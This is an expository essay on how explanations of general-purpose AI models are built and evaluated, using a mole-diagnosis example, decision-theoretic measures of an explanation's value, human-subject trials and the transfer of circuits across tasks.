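# Explaining general-purpose AI models: how far explanations reach and whether they improve decisions

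## What counts as an explanation, and what changes when a model has many uses

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a model produced a given output. Engineers build modern models by running a training procedure rather than by writing rules. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and nobody can read a reason off those numbers. A doctor or a judge who receives an output therefore sees only a verdict and perhaps a score. An explanation is whatever the system adds about where the verdict came from, such as a coloured overlay on a photograph, a list of the inputs that mattered most, or a paragraph of reasons. Many of these are *post-hoc explanations*, which a method or a model produces after the output and which may not reflect how the model computed it.

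Researchers developed many explanation methods on models built for one task. Many people now use a *general-purpose model* instead, which developers train on broad data and users apply to many tasks, including some the developers did not foresee. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) named such systems "foundation models".

### Four explanations of one flagged mole

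In an invented case, a doctor uploads a photograph of a mole to a model that accepts images and text. Before taking the picture, a nurse drew a ring around the mole in purple ink. The model's output is "suspicious, possible melanoma", with a score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the doctor has to decide whether to cut the mole out.

(The ink is not far-fetched. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* cites a dermatology study in which skin markings raised the melanoma scores that neural networks gave to harmless moles. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* lists rulers, coloured circles and gel bubbles among the stray objects in a widely used archive of skin images.)

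An *attention map* displays the weights with which a network combines information from different parts of its input. Models of this kind cut the input into small pieces, called tokens, and compute each new word from a weighted mixture of the tokens before it. Software can lay the weights over the photograph, so that the doctor sees a glow where they are large. Researchers can also add them up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, did this for MedGemma-4B, a medical model that takes images and text. Writing $A_i$ for the weight on token $i$ and $V$ for the set of image tokens, they computed the image's share of the attention:

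$$\frac{\sum_{i \in V} A_i}{\sum_{j} A_j}$$

On one collection of skin photographs, the image received 2.85% of the weight when the model was prompted for a diagnosis directly and 3.98% when it was prompted for a description first. These figures show where the network could draw information from, but not what it did with that information.

*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a score that is meant to show how much the feature contributed to one output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes the result for a text as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, with one score per token, and classifies the methods for computing it. The simplest method is to remove or cover part of the input and run the model again. Other methods use gradients (how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly), fit a simple model that imitates the large one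 for inputs close to this one (LIME is the best-known), or average a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features (Shapley values, a tool from game theory).

Suppose covering the ink ring lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.45, while blurring the mole's ragged border lowers it only to 0.74. The ring then gets an attribution of 0.35 and the border 0.06. For images, attributions are usually displayed as a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its positive or negative contribution. According to *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), this is the most common type of explanation for image classifiers.

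*Stated reasons* are text that a language model gives as its grounds for an answer, before or after it, such as "The mole has an irregular border and several colours." Reasons given after the answer cannot have influenced it. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text a language model writes before its final answer. It can influence the answer because the model computes later words partly from earlier ones, but it may omit something that strongly influenced the answer.

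Wang and colleagues hid the lesion in 200 photographs and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. It gave one for 88% of them, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. In one example from the paper, the model supported its diagnosis with the stock description of that cancer, although the lesion was hidden. When instructed to describe the visible features before giving a diagnosis, the model declined to diagnose 72% of the masked photographs, up from 12%.

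Engineers can also design a system so that the words in its explanation are tied to the computation behind its decision. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that first predicts whether each of several known characteristics of melanoma is present, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. The clinician then sees the names of those characteristics, with white outlines around the regions where the system detected them. This is very different from free text written after the decision, although the two can look similar on a screen.

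The fourth kind, an *account of a model's internal computation*, starts from the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, looked inside a skin-tumour classifier for concepts that dermatologists use, such as the blue-whitish veil, a hazy blue patch that strongly suggests melanoma. They collected the network's activations for images with the veil and images without it, and trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary then stands for "veil" inside the network. Next they asked, for each image $x$ in the set $X$ of images of one class, whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the class. If $S(x)$ is the rate at which the score changes, the concept's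 score is the share of images for which the answer is yes:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

They compared the result with directions obtained from random labels to guard against flukes. The score describes a whole class of images, so it gives the doctor no direct account of this particular mole. It also doesn't measure how large each effect is.

Unlike that method, sparse autoencoders don't need anyone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one image, and then rebuilds the original activations from the list. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) applies them to general medical image models and finds features that correspond to anatomy and that people can describe in words. In the invented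 case, an analyst might find a feature that responds to purple ink, but example photographs would not be enough to confirm that interpretation. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier work on vision models that interpretations of features should also rest on controlled interventions, which here means switching the ink feature off and checking whether the 0.80 falls.

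### Faithful, plausible, useful

Three questions about any of these explanations are easy to confuse. The first is *faithfulness*, or how closely an explanation reflects what produced the output. The second is *plausibility*, or how convincing it seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found that many papers conflated these two and urged researchers to keep them separate. The third is whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

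Suppose the mole is harmless and the model flagged it because of the ink. The attribution map highlights the ring of ink, which is faithful but looks absurd to a dermatologist. If she concludes that the flag is worthless, she spares the patient an operation, and an implausible explanation has improved the decision. If she instead concludes that the map is broken and follows the flag, the map has not helped her. The sentence about the irregular border is plausible but unfaithful, and it makes her more likely to operate.

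A second patient has a melanoma with no ink near it. The model responded to the mole's ragged border, and the explanation points to that border. The explanation is faithful and plausible, but it does not change the doctor's decision, because she had already seen the border herself and decided to operate.

An unfaithful explanation can also help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation alerts them to wrong outputs, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its decision. Better decisions therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Readers cannot confirm faithfulness by inspecting the explanation either, because they would already have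 to understand the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who did would not need the explanation.

A correct argument for a model's answer is different from an accurate account of how the model reached it, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that separates the two. For example, a paragraph may give sound textbook reasons for suspecting melanoma and still misdescribe what the model did.

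*Simulatability* is closer to a practical check. It measures how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. A doctor who has seen the map with the glowing ring should be able to predict the model's output after the nurse wipes off the ink and takes a new picture. The sentence about the border would lead her to wrongly predict no change.

*Decision quality* is a score for the decisions people make, based on whether they are correct and how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose doctors judge whether each of 100 moles is harmless, and they see the model's output but no explanation. In a trial, this is called the *prediction-only condition*. The model is right on 80 moles and wrong on 20. The doctors follow 76 of the right outputs and 14 of the wrong ones. Their *reliance*, how often they follow the output, is 90%. Their *overreliance*, how often they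 follow it when it is wrong, is 14 out of 20. Their *error recovery*, how often they reject a wrong output and choose the right answer, is 6 out of 20. They therefore judge 82 moles correctly, 76 by following the model and 6 by rejecting its output. If there were more than two possible answers, a doctor could reject a wrong output and still choose another wrong answer, so the overreliance and error recovery counts might not add up to 20.

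Suppose the doctors are now also given an explanation, and they follow 70 of the right outputs and 10 of the wrong ones. Error recovery rises from 30% to 50%, but the number of correct decisions falls from 82 to 80. The *value of explanation* is the change in decision quality from adding the explanation to what the person already has, so it is minus two here if all errors are equally bad.

But suppose the four extra rescues were melanomas that the model had called harmless, and the six extra mistakes were harmless moles removed unnecessarily. If one missed melanoma is as bad as ten needless operations, and each needless operation counts as one unit of harm, the explanation prevents 40 units and causes 6, so its value is positive. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) base their evaluation method on this dependence of value on the decision at hand. They treat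 an explanation as a signal and value it by how much it can improve a specified decision.

### One job, or whatever the user types

How hard these questions are to answer depends on how many uses the model has. Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial classifier approved for the market, has one. Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* that it was trained on 129,487 images taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument dermatologists use to examine skin. The classifier takes each image at 299 by 299 pixels and outputs a number between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 classed as malignant.

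The classifier's errors fit in a table. On 350 lesions photographed through a dermatoscope, it missed 23 of 195 malignant or premalignant ones, including 8 of 106 melanomas, and wrongly flagged 48 of 155 benign ones, including 13 of 27 blood vessel growths. Someone checking an explanation method for this classifier can collect examples from each row and work through them.

Even so, the list applies only to the kind of image used to produce it. When Vollmer and colleagues gave the classifier ordinary close-up photographs of the same lesions, it missed 77 of the 195 malignant ones. This use falls outside the training conditions, but a developer can name it in advance and test it.

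With a general-purpose model, the user chooses the task, often by typing a sentence, and there is no table to start from. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is the standard early example. Bommasani and colleagues describe how users could adapt it to a new task by describing the task in a prompt, which nobody had specifically trained it to do or anticipated. People soon found that after being shown a few additions of small numbers, it could usually add two new numbers correctly, and that it could write short pieces of code that mostly worked.

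Validating an explanation method on film reviews does not show whether it works on arithmetic. Bommasani and colleagues list several possible explanations for a model's answer to a sum: the two numbers in the prompt, examples of addition in the training data, or a mechanism inside the network that might perform addition or might only correlate with it. They warn that an explanation of one behaviour may not apply even to similar inputs, let alone to other tasks.

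### The case for explaining

Advocates of explanations had practical aims from the start. David Gunning wrote the best-known statement of these aims in 2017 for the US defence research agency DARPA: explanations should let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) quotes this statement and also describes the hope that users will recognise and correct wrong predictions, and that explanations will serve fairness and accountability.

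The ink ring illustrates the argument that explanations help people catch errors. A doctor who sees that the score depends on a pen mark has a reason to overrule it that the score alone would not have given her. For explanations to help in this way in general, those of wrong outputs have to look different to the reader from those of right ones.

Trust is a more delicate aim, because more confidence is a gain only where the model deserves it. This is why Gunning's formula includes the word "appropriately". Lucieri and colleagues observe that doctors hesitate to adopt diagnostic software they don't understand, and they expect evidence that a network uses dermatologists' own concepts to raise confidence. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an unsound explanation can lead people to trust an unsound model more than they otherwise would.

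Accountability does not depend on the user's performance in the same way. Lucieri and colleagues read the European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, as entitling people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Someone seeking that explanation wants the real reason, whether or not it would have changed the outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it has legal consequences.

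Alufaisan and colleagues argue that explanations can fully deliver fairness and accountability only if they lead to better human decisions, and that at a minimum they should not make decisions worse. They also give a reason to doubt that explanations will improve decisions by themselves: people decide largely by rules of thumb, and more information, even relevant information, does not necessarily improve their decisions.

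## Stating the decision and working out how much an explanation could add

If doctors in a trial make the right call 54% of the time both with a heatmap beside the model's prediction and with the prediction alone, the heatmap may be useless, or the scans may contain so little information that nobody could have scored above 55%. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that a "concrete task" without more precise guidance leaves it unclear whether a technique worked. In the framework that Guo and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers state the decision formally and work out the best attainable score before they recruit participants.

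### The parts of a decision

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. The *state* $s$ is the relevant fact she cannot see, coded 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Her *action* $a$ is 1 for a biopsy and 0 for none. The *utility* $u(a,s)$ scores each pairing of action and state. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ either way, because nobody then learns whether the patient had the disease. The *prior* is the chance of disease before anyone looks at the patient. The *signals* are what the doctor sees before choosing: the patient's features $X$ (a scan, say), the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ and the explanation $Z$. The analyst also needs to know how often each combination of signals goes with disease.

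In an invented clinic with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, half the patients have a 0.7 chance of disease and half have a 0.1 chance. The scan shows which half a patient belongs to. A biopsy's average score equals the patient's chance of disease, so it beats skipping whenever that chance is above 0.5.

Without any signals, the doctor has to treat everybody alike, and the best she can do is

$$R_\varnothing = \max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,[u(a,s)]$$

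With signals $V$, she can choose the best action separately for each thing she might see:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,[u(a,s) \mid V = v]\Big]$$

The scores at the clinic are easy to work out by hand.

| Policy | Patients at 0.7 | Patients at 0.1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everyone | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Skip everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Biopsy only the patients at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
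| Biopsy 80% and 20% of the two groups | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Biopsy 90% and 30% of the two groups | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

So $R_\varnothing$ is 0.50 and ideal use of the scan gives 0.60. Real doctors are less consistent. If they biopsy 80% of the high-risk patients and 20% of the low-risk ones, they score 0.54, so an explanation of the scan can raise their score by at most 0.06. If an explanation makes disease easier to picture and leads them to biopsy 90% and 30% instead, they find more disease, but the harm from the extra needless biopsies outweighs that benefit and the score falls to 0.53.

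Even ideal use of a model often has bad outcomes. Three in ten of the high-risk patients turn out to be healthy, though biopsying them was still the right decision. For this reason, Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to measures that grade reliance by outcome. They imagine two loan applicants with identical files, one of whom repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the lender was right to follow the model in one case and wrong in the other, although she had no way to tell the applicants apart. They prefer to judge whether she followed the model when it was more likely than she was to be right.

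### Three values for one explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. The *theoretic value* is the gap between ideal use of the features and the best fixed policy, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, which is 0.10 at the clinic. It is the most that an explanation could help someone gain from the scan. If it is tiny, there is little reason to run a trial.

The *potential human-complementary value* allows for what people already know. Write $\hat{Y}^H$ for the person's own judgement. The quantity is

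$$R_{\hat{Y}^H \cup X} - R_{\hat{Y}^H}$$

or how much an ideal reasoner who can see the doctor's decisions would gain from seeing the scan as well. At the clinic, 58% of the patients whom the doctors choose to biopsy have the disease, against 22% of those they skip. An ideal reasoner who saw only those decisions could do no better than copy them and score 0.54. With the scan she would score 0.60, so the complementary value is 0.06.

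The two numbers can differ widely. In a house-pricing example, Guo and colleagues estimate that knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduces an ideal reasoner's average percentage error by 24.2 points. If the reasoner also has a person's own price estimate, those facts reduce the error by only 9 points, because people had already used most of the information in their estimates.

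The *behavioural value* is the value of explanation measured in a trial, with real people in place of the ideal reasoner. At the clinic it is $0.53 - 0.54 = -0.01$. It can be negative, unlike the other two values, which assume an ideal reasoner who can always ignore a signal.

All three depend on the utility, just as the value of explaining the moles did. If one missed case is again as bad as ten needless biopsies, $\varepsilon$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. Even the low-risk patients are then above the threshold, so everybody should have a biopsy. The theoretic value of the scan drops to zero, because no scan would change what the doctor ought to do. Yet moving the doctors from 80% and 20% to 90% and 30% now raises their score from about 0.34 to 0.37, because more biopsies improve the score under these weights. Guo and colleagues point out that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic one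 when people start out below the best fixed policy. The clinic would do better still with a rule to biopsy everyone, which scores 0.40 and needs no explanation.

Doctors disagree about such weights, and may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for young and old patients. For these cases, Guo and colleagues suggest computing the theoretic value at every possible threshold and reporting the lowest. This is a severe test, and at the clinic the lowest value is zero, because at a threshold of 0.9 nobody should have a biopsy whatever the scan shows. A hospital would probably learn more from a narrower range of thresholds that doctors could defend.

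The decision can also concern the model itself. In another of the paper's examples, a lender's model has rejected a loan applicant, who wants to know what to change to be approved. The state is the gap between the prediction she wants and the prediction for her changed application. An accurate account of the model's behaviour is directly useful to her, whether or not the model accurately predicts who repays.

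### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Proposition 1 of the paper says that for an ideal reasoner who already has the features and the prediction, an explanation computed from those two adds nothing:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The reason is that the explanation method is a fixed function, $Z = \mathcal{E}(\hat{Y}, X)$. Anyone who has the scan and the prediction, and who knows the method, could draw the heatmap herself. In symbols,

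$$p(x, \hat{y}, z \mid s) = \mathbf{1}[z = \mathcal{E}(\hat{y}, x)] \cdot p(x, \hat{y} \mid s)$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if $z$ is the heatmap that the method produces for this scan and 0 otherwise. That term does not involve $s$, so it cancels when the reasoner updates her beliefs. Her estimate of the chance of disease is the same with the heatmap as without it, and so is her best action.

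Guo and colleagues derive this from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If someone can produce one signal from another without looking at the state, the new signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision. The heatmap can be produced from the scan and the prediction, so adding it to them doesn't increase their value. Adding it doesn't reduce their value either, because anyone who has all three can ignore the heatmap.

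The proposition implies that a heatmap can help only people who fail to use all the information in front of them, so whoever proposes one should be able to say what those people are failing to do. It does not prove that explanations are useless, because the ideal reasoner knows how often every possible scan goes with disease, and no radiologist knows that. By the same argument, the ideal reasoner has no use for the model's prediction either, since it is also a function of the scan.

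### Text that tells the reader something new

The proof requires the explanation to be a function of information the reader already has. Heatmaps meet that condition, but a paragraph from a general-purpose model may not. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the proposition's premise. Suppose the model can search the hospital's records and the doctor has not read them. Among the high-risk patients, a quarter had an earlier biopsy that found the same spot harmless, which puts their chance of disease at 0.1. The rest are at 0.9, so the group average is still 0.7. If the model's paragraph mentions the earlier biopsy, an ideal reasoner skips those patients, and her score rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The explanation helps even her because it contains a fact that was in neither the scan nor the prediction.

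The case is less clear when the paragraph includes facts that the model picked up in training. It might say that a drug the patient takes raises the risk of skin cancer, which the doctor never learned. The proposition still holds formally, since the model produced its text from the same input that the doctor has, but only because the ideal reasoner by definition already knows everything that bears on the disease. A doctor who reasons flawlessly from her own knowledge would still learn something from the sentence, and it could rightly change her decision.

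*REV* (2022) measures part of this by scoring a written rationale on how much new information it provides to justify a label, and it penalises vacuous rationales. An invented earlier biopsy might still score well, because new information that supports a label can be false. An ideal reasoner would know how often the model makes things up and discount its text accordingly. Ordinary readers may not, so although text can help them more than a heatmap can, it can also mislead them in ways a heatmap can't.

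### People who fall short of the ideal

Guo and colleagues sketch the kinds of people an explanation could help. One is a *misinformed* doctor, who in effect sees a blurred version of the scan. An explanation is useful to her if she can read it with less effort than the scan itself. Another is a *misoptimising* doctor, who has the right probabilities but chooses erratically, perhaps because she is short of time. She can use the explanation to check the prediction. If the highlighted features are roughly the ones she would have looked at, she raises her estimate $q$ that the prediction is right, and then gives it that much weight against her own choice:

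$$a = q \cdot \hat{y} + (1 - q) \cdot a_{\text{own}}$$

An *uninformed* person does not know how the features or the predictions relate to the disease, so she has nothing to check against. She would need the explanation to state how likely the prediction is to be correct.

These are sketches of mechanisms, and the paper doesn't claim that actual doctors fit them neatly, but they show how much a designer has to assume about the reader. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) formalizes the same difficulty for an algorithm that shows a person only some of the features of a case. If she takes the displayed values at face value, simple ways of choosing the features are nearly optimal. If she also considers why the algorithm chose those features, the best method is more complicated and may confuse people who don't consider this.

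Feature attributions usually describe what influenced the prediction. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) instead bases its explanation on how much can be learned about the true state from the available information, and reports better performance than with an existing method. Its framework uses an ideal reasoner only as a benchmark and doesn't assume that people reason ideally.

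### Two trials, one with room to improve

In real data, every review or scan is unique, so an ideal reasoner who had seen each one once, with its answer, would remember the answers and score 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar items into clusters, and they reject any grouping on which the reasoner does noticeably worse on data held back from the estimate. The resulting ceiling strictly applies only to people who see the clusters, so participants who read the full text might notice something the clustering discarded and beat the "ideal" score.

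The method also needs a dataset with true answers for the decision in question. In a chest-scan example, Guo and colleagues had to use two blood tests as a proxy for whether patients had heart disease, and they inferred the doctors' decisions from written reports. They concede that past data may be a poor guide for some decisions, such as which unusual start-up to fund. Developers of a general-purpose model have a more basic problem, since they cannot collect data on a use that nobody has thought of yet.

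The paper reanalyses two well-known trials, counting one point for each right answer. In the first, from Lai and Tan's (2018) *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other workers had written the fakes. Each arm had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. The model was a simple word-based classifier that was right 87% of the time.

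| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heatmap to the label raised people's scores by 10.6 points, which is a large behavioural value. People who saw only the label could have improved by at least 25 points, because they would have scored 87% by following every label.

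It is less clear that the heatmap helped people tell good labels from bad ones. With it, they followed the label 78.7% of the time. If they had followed that share of labels regardless of whether the labels were right, they would have scored $0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13$, or 71.2%. They scored 72.5%, so on this rough calculation nearly all of the gain came from following a good model more often. Other results in the trial fit this reading. Highlighting ten random words also made people follow the label significantly more. A false statement that the model was only 50% accurate did the same, until the researchers reworded it as "correct 5 out of 10 times".

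The second trial, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), left much less to gain. Online workers, around 100 in each arm, judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The researchers chose unambiguous reviews and selected them so that the model was right on 84%, about as often as people were. People scored 82% alone, 89% in the baseline condition, which showed the model's label and confidence, and 88% when the display also highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. The difference between 89% and 88% was not statistically significant, and book reviews gave the same pattern. Highlighting phrases that one of the researchers had chosen by hand did no better than the automatic highlights.

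At 89%, even a perfect explanation could have added at most 11 points. The baseline matters too. Lai and Tan's participants didn't know how good the model was unless someone told them, and a heatmap seems to have worked as a substitute for telling them. Bansal and colleagues had already given people a calibrated confidence score for each review, so that part of the benefit was gone before the explanation arrived. (The choice of control arm can decide the result of a trial in this way.)

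Explanations can also fail to help when there is plenty of room for improvement. Bansal and colleagues also used 20 law-school admission questions, on which the model was right 65% of the time and people working alone 67%. Each question has one correct answer that a good enough reasoner can work out from the text, so the theoretic value is as large as it could be. Written arguments for the model's answer still brought no significant gain over showing its confidence. The arguments had the same tone and were about equally concise whether the model was right or wrong. For both the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's top answer lowered accuracy when that answer was wrong. A small theoretic value is therefore a good reason to leave out an explanation, but a large one doesn't show that any particular explanation will help.

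### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that many explanations fail because an explanation improves a decision only so far as it lets the person verify the answer. In one of their examples, a model says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and it highlights one. Finding a route may take a long time, but anyone can trace a highlighted one in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. If it does, the answer may still be right, because another route may exist. How much an explanation helps also depends on the exact question. If the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, they expect a route to one of them to be little help, whereas the shortest routes to all three would answer the question.

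Highlighted words in a review don't work like this. They may show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to judge the review. An explanation can sometimes expose a blunder, as with the ink ring around the mole. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because models often go wrong for reasons that look sensible, and an answer reached for a bad reason may still be correct. Even a reader who rightly rejects the output has to solve the case from scratch. They also consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, because a justification made up afterwards can still help someone who can check it.

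Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 comparisons from published trials, showing whether a person and a model together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five comparisons where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the prediction and its confidence also outperformed both the person alone and the model alone. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

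Guo and colleagues reply that verification is too strong a requirement. Only someone who knows nothing about the task strictly needs an explanation that indicates whether the answer is correct. Someone who knows a little can benefit from an explanation that helps her use what she already knows, if it fits her own understanding and can correct a mistake she was making.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A highlighted route can be computed from the maze itself, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from it either, and it helps people only because solving mazes is slow. Verification is then one especially dependable way to help people use information they already have. The two sides do disagree about cases like the hotel reviews. The heatmap is a success by Guo and colleagues' measure of behavioural value, because people did 10.6 points better with it. Fok and Weld list it as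 a failure because people's 72.5% is still below the model's 87%. Fok and Weld have a point about where such gains come from, since an explanation that makes people follow the model more often helps when the model is better than they are and does harm when it is worse.

With a general-purpose model, the decision can change from one question to the next, and so can the opportunity to check the answer. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that both highlight text. One highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, which is enough for the reader to check the answer. The other highlights the cheerful opening of a film review whose last line calls the film terrible, so the reader can't judge the review's sentiment from the highlight alone.

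## Working out which uses an explanation covers

A hospital may check an explanation of how its model classifies moles, and then start using the same model to sort patients' letters. How far the explanation covers the new use depends on how much of the network does both jobs. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "one model–many models" question. On one view, a general-purpose model has a limited stock of mechanisms, for jobs such as comparing quantities or working out what a word means, and combines them in many tasks. Someone who understood these mechanisms would already understand much of any new use. On the other view, the model is closer to a large collection of specialised models, so each use needs its own investigation. Bommasani and colleagues thought it unlikely, for instance, that the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with those it uses to translate English into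 French.

The same question arises when developers adapt a base model by attaching an extra component or retraining some of its parameters. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, treat this as a matter of degree, because more complex adaptations leave less of the original model intact. They also expect a large part of a pretrained model to contribute nothing meaningful to any one specialised task, but they base this on the size of such models, not on measurements.

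### Circuits that carry over and circuits that don't

Researchers study whether a model uses the same mechanism for different tasks by looking for *circuits*, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out most of the computation for a task. Bommasani and colleagues suggested finding the mechanism a model uses to add two numbers, then checking whether it also uses that mechanism in word problems. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The researchers identified the circuit that models use for sums written in digits and looked for it when the sums were written in three verbal formats. How well the circuit carried over accounted for which formats were hardest, which models performed best and which individual problems they solved. Models rarely solved a problem without using the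 numeric circuit, but using it wasn't always enough.

Sun (2025) found in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that a circuit's stability across inputs predicts how well a model solves problems that are longer, structured differently or combined in new ways. The pattern also held for questions about sports, even though there is no obvious algorithm for answering them.

Other experiments found much less sharing, even within a single task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. When the researchers paraphrased the test sentences, the resulting circuits fell into two groups that had almost nothing in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially.

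*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) puts numbers on this for three models. The researchers wrote several variants of each task, found a circuit for each variant on 600 prompts, and tried it out on 200 prompts from another variant. Let $f(C, D)$ be how faithfully circuit $C$ alone reproduces the model's behaviour on prompts $D$. The loss from using variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$ is then

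$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and seven in neither. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) worked. Some of the pairs that failed in both directions came from the narrow task of completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

Mechanisms carry over to some tasks but not others, and people can't tell which by looking at the tasks. For example, sums in digits and sums in words sometimes share a circuit, but two paraphrases of a grammar test may not, even though they look more alike. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and mechanisms could carry over either more often or less often in the larger models.

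### New inputs, new meanings and new surroundings

The most obvious reason an explanation might not cover a new use is that the new inputs differ from the ones it was based on. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, the model relies on a hospital tag printed on some of the images. If she inspects heatmaps only for untagged X-rays, they can't highlight the tag, and she may conclude that the model relies on the joint. That conclusion will be wrong for tagged X-rays.

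People can also change what they take the output to mean while the inputs stay the same. Suppose the mole clinic has used its score to choose patients for biopsy, and a manager starts using it to decide who can safely wait longest. The explanation still correctly attributes the score to the ragged border. But the manager needs to know how fast each case will get worse, which the model never estimated, so an accurate explanation of the score doesn't help with the new decision. In decision theory terms, the state has changed, and testing the explanation against the model's behaviour can't reveal this.

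The third change is to the instructions, tools and other software around the model. The clinic's supplier might add a hidden instruction to "err on the side of caution", or let the model read earlier letters about the patient. The same photograph may then get a different answer, and a heatmap over the photograph cannot show the influence of the instruction or the letters. Small changes of wording can matter. Bommasani and colleagues mention that GPT-3's accuracy in classifying film reviews depended on whether the prompt continued with "Her sentiment towards the film was" or "My overall feeling was that the movie was".

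Longer conversations cause similar trouble for tools that read a model's internals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that detect some property from a model's activations, for Google's Gemini models. The probes performed worse when the input was very long or the conversation had several turns, both of which are routine when people use an assistant.

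### How far 300 successful tests reach

Suppose an analyst has an explanation precise enough to predict the model's output, such as "it flags any mole with a ragged border". She draws 300 inputs at random from the model's present use, predicts each output from the explanation, and is right every time. If the explanation failed on a share $p$ of such inputs, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the largest $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, she solves

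$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 0.01$. Her tests therefore support an error rate of at most about 1% on inputs like those. (A quick approximation is three divided by the number of tests. A single failure among the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.)

Now let a share $u$ of the inputs in a new use resemble nothing she tested. She has no evidence about them, so in the worst case the explanation is wrong on every one. The guaranteed bound becomes

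$$B = (1-u)\,p + u$$

If $u$ is a fifth, $B$ is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2$, or about 21%. Ten times as many tests of the old kind would hardly improve $B$.

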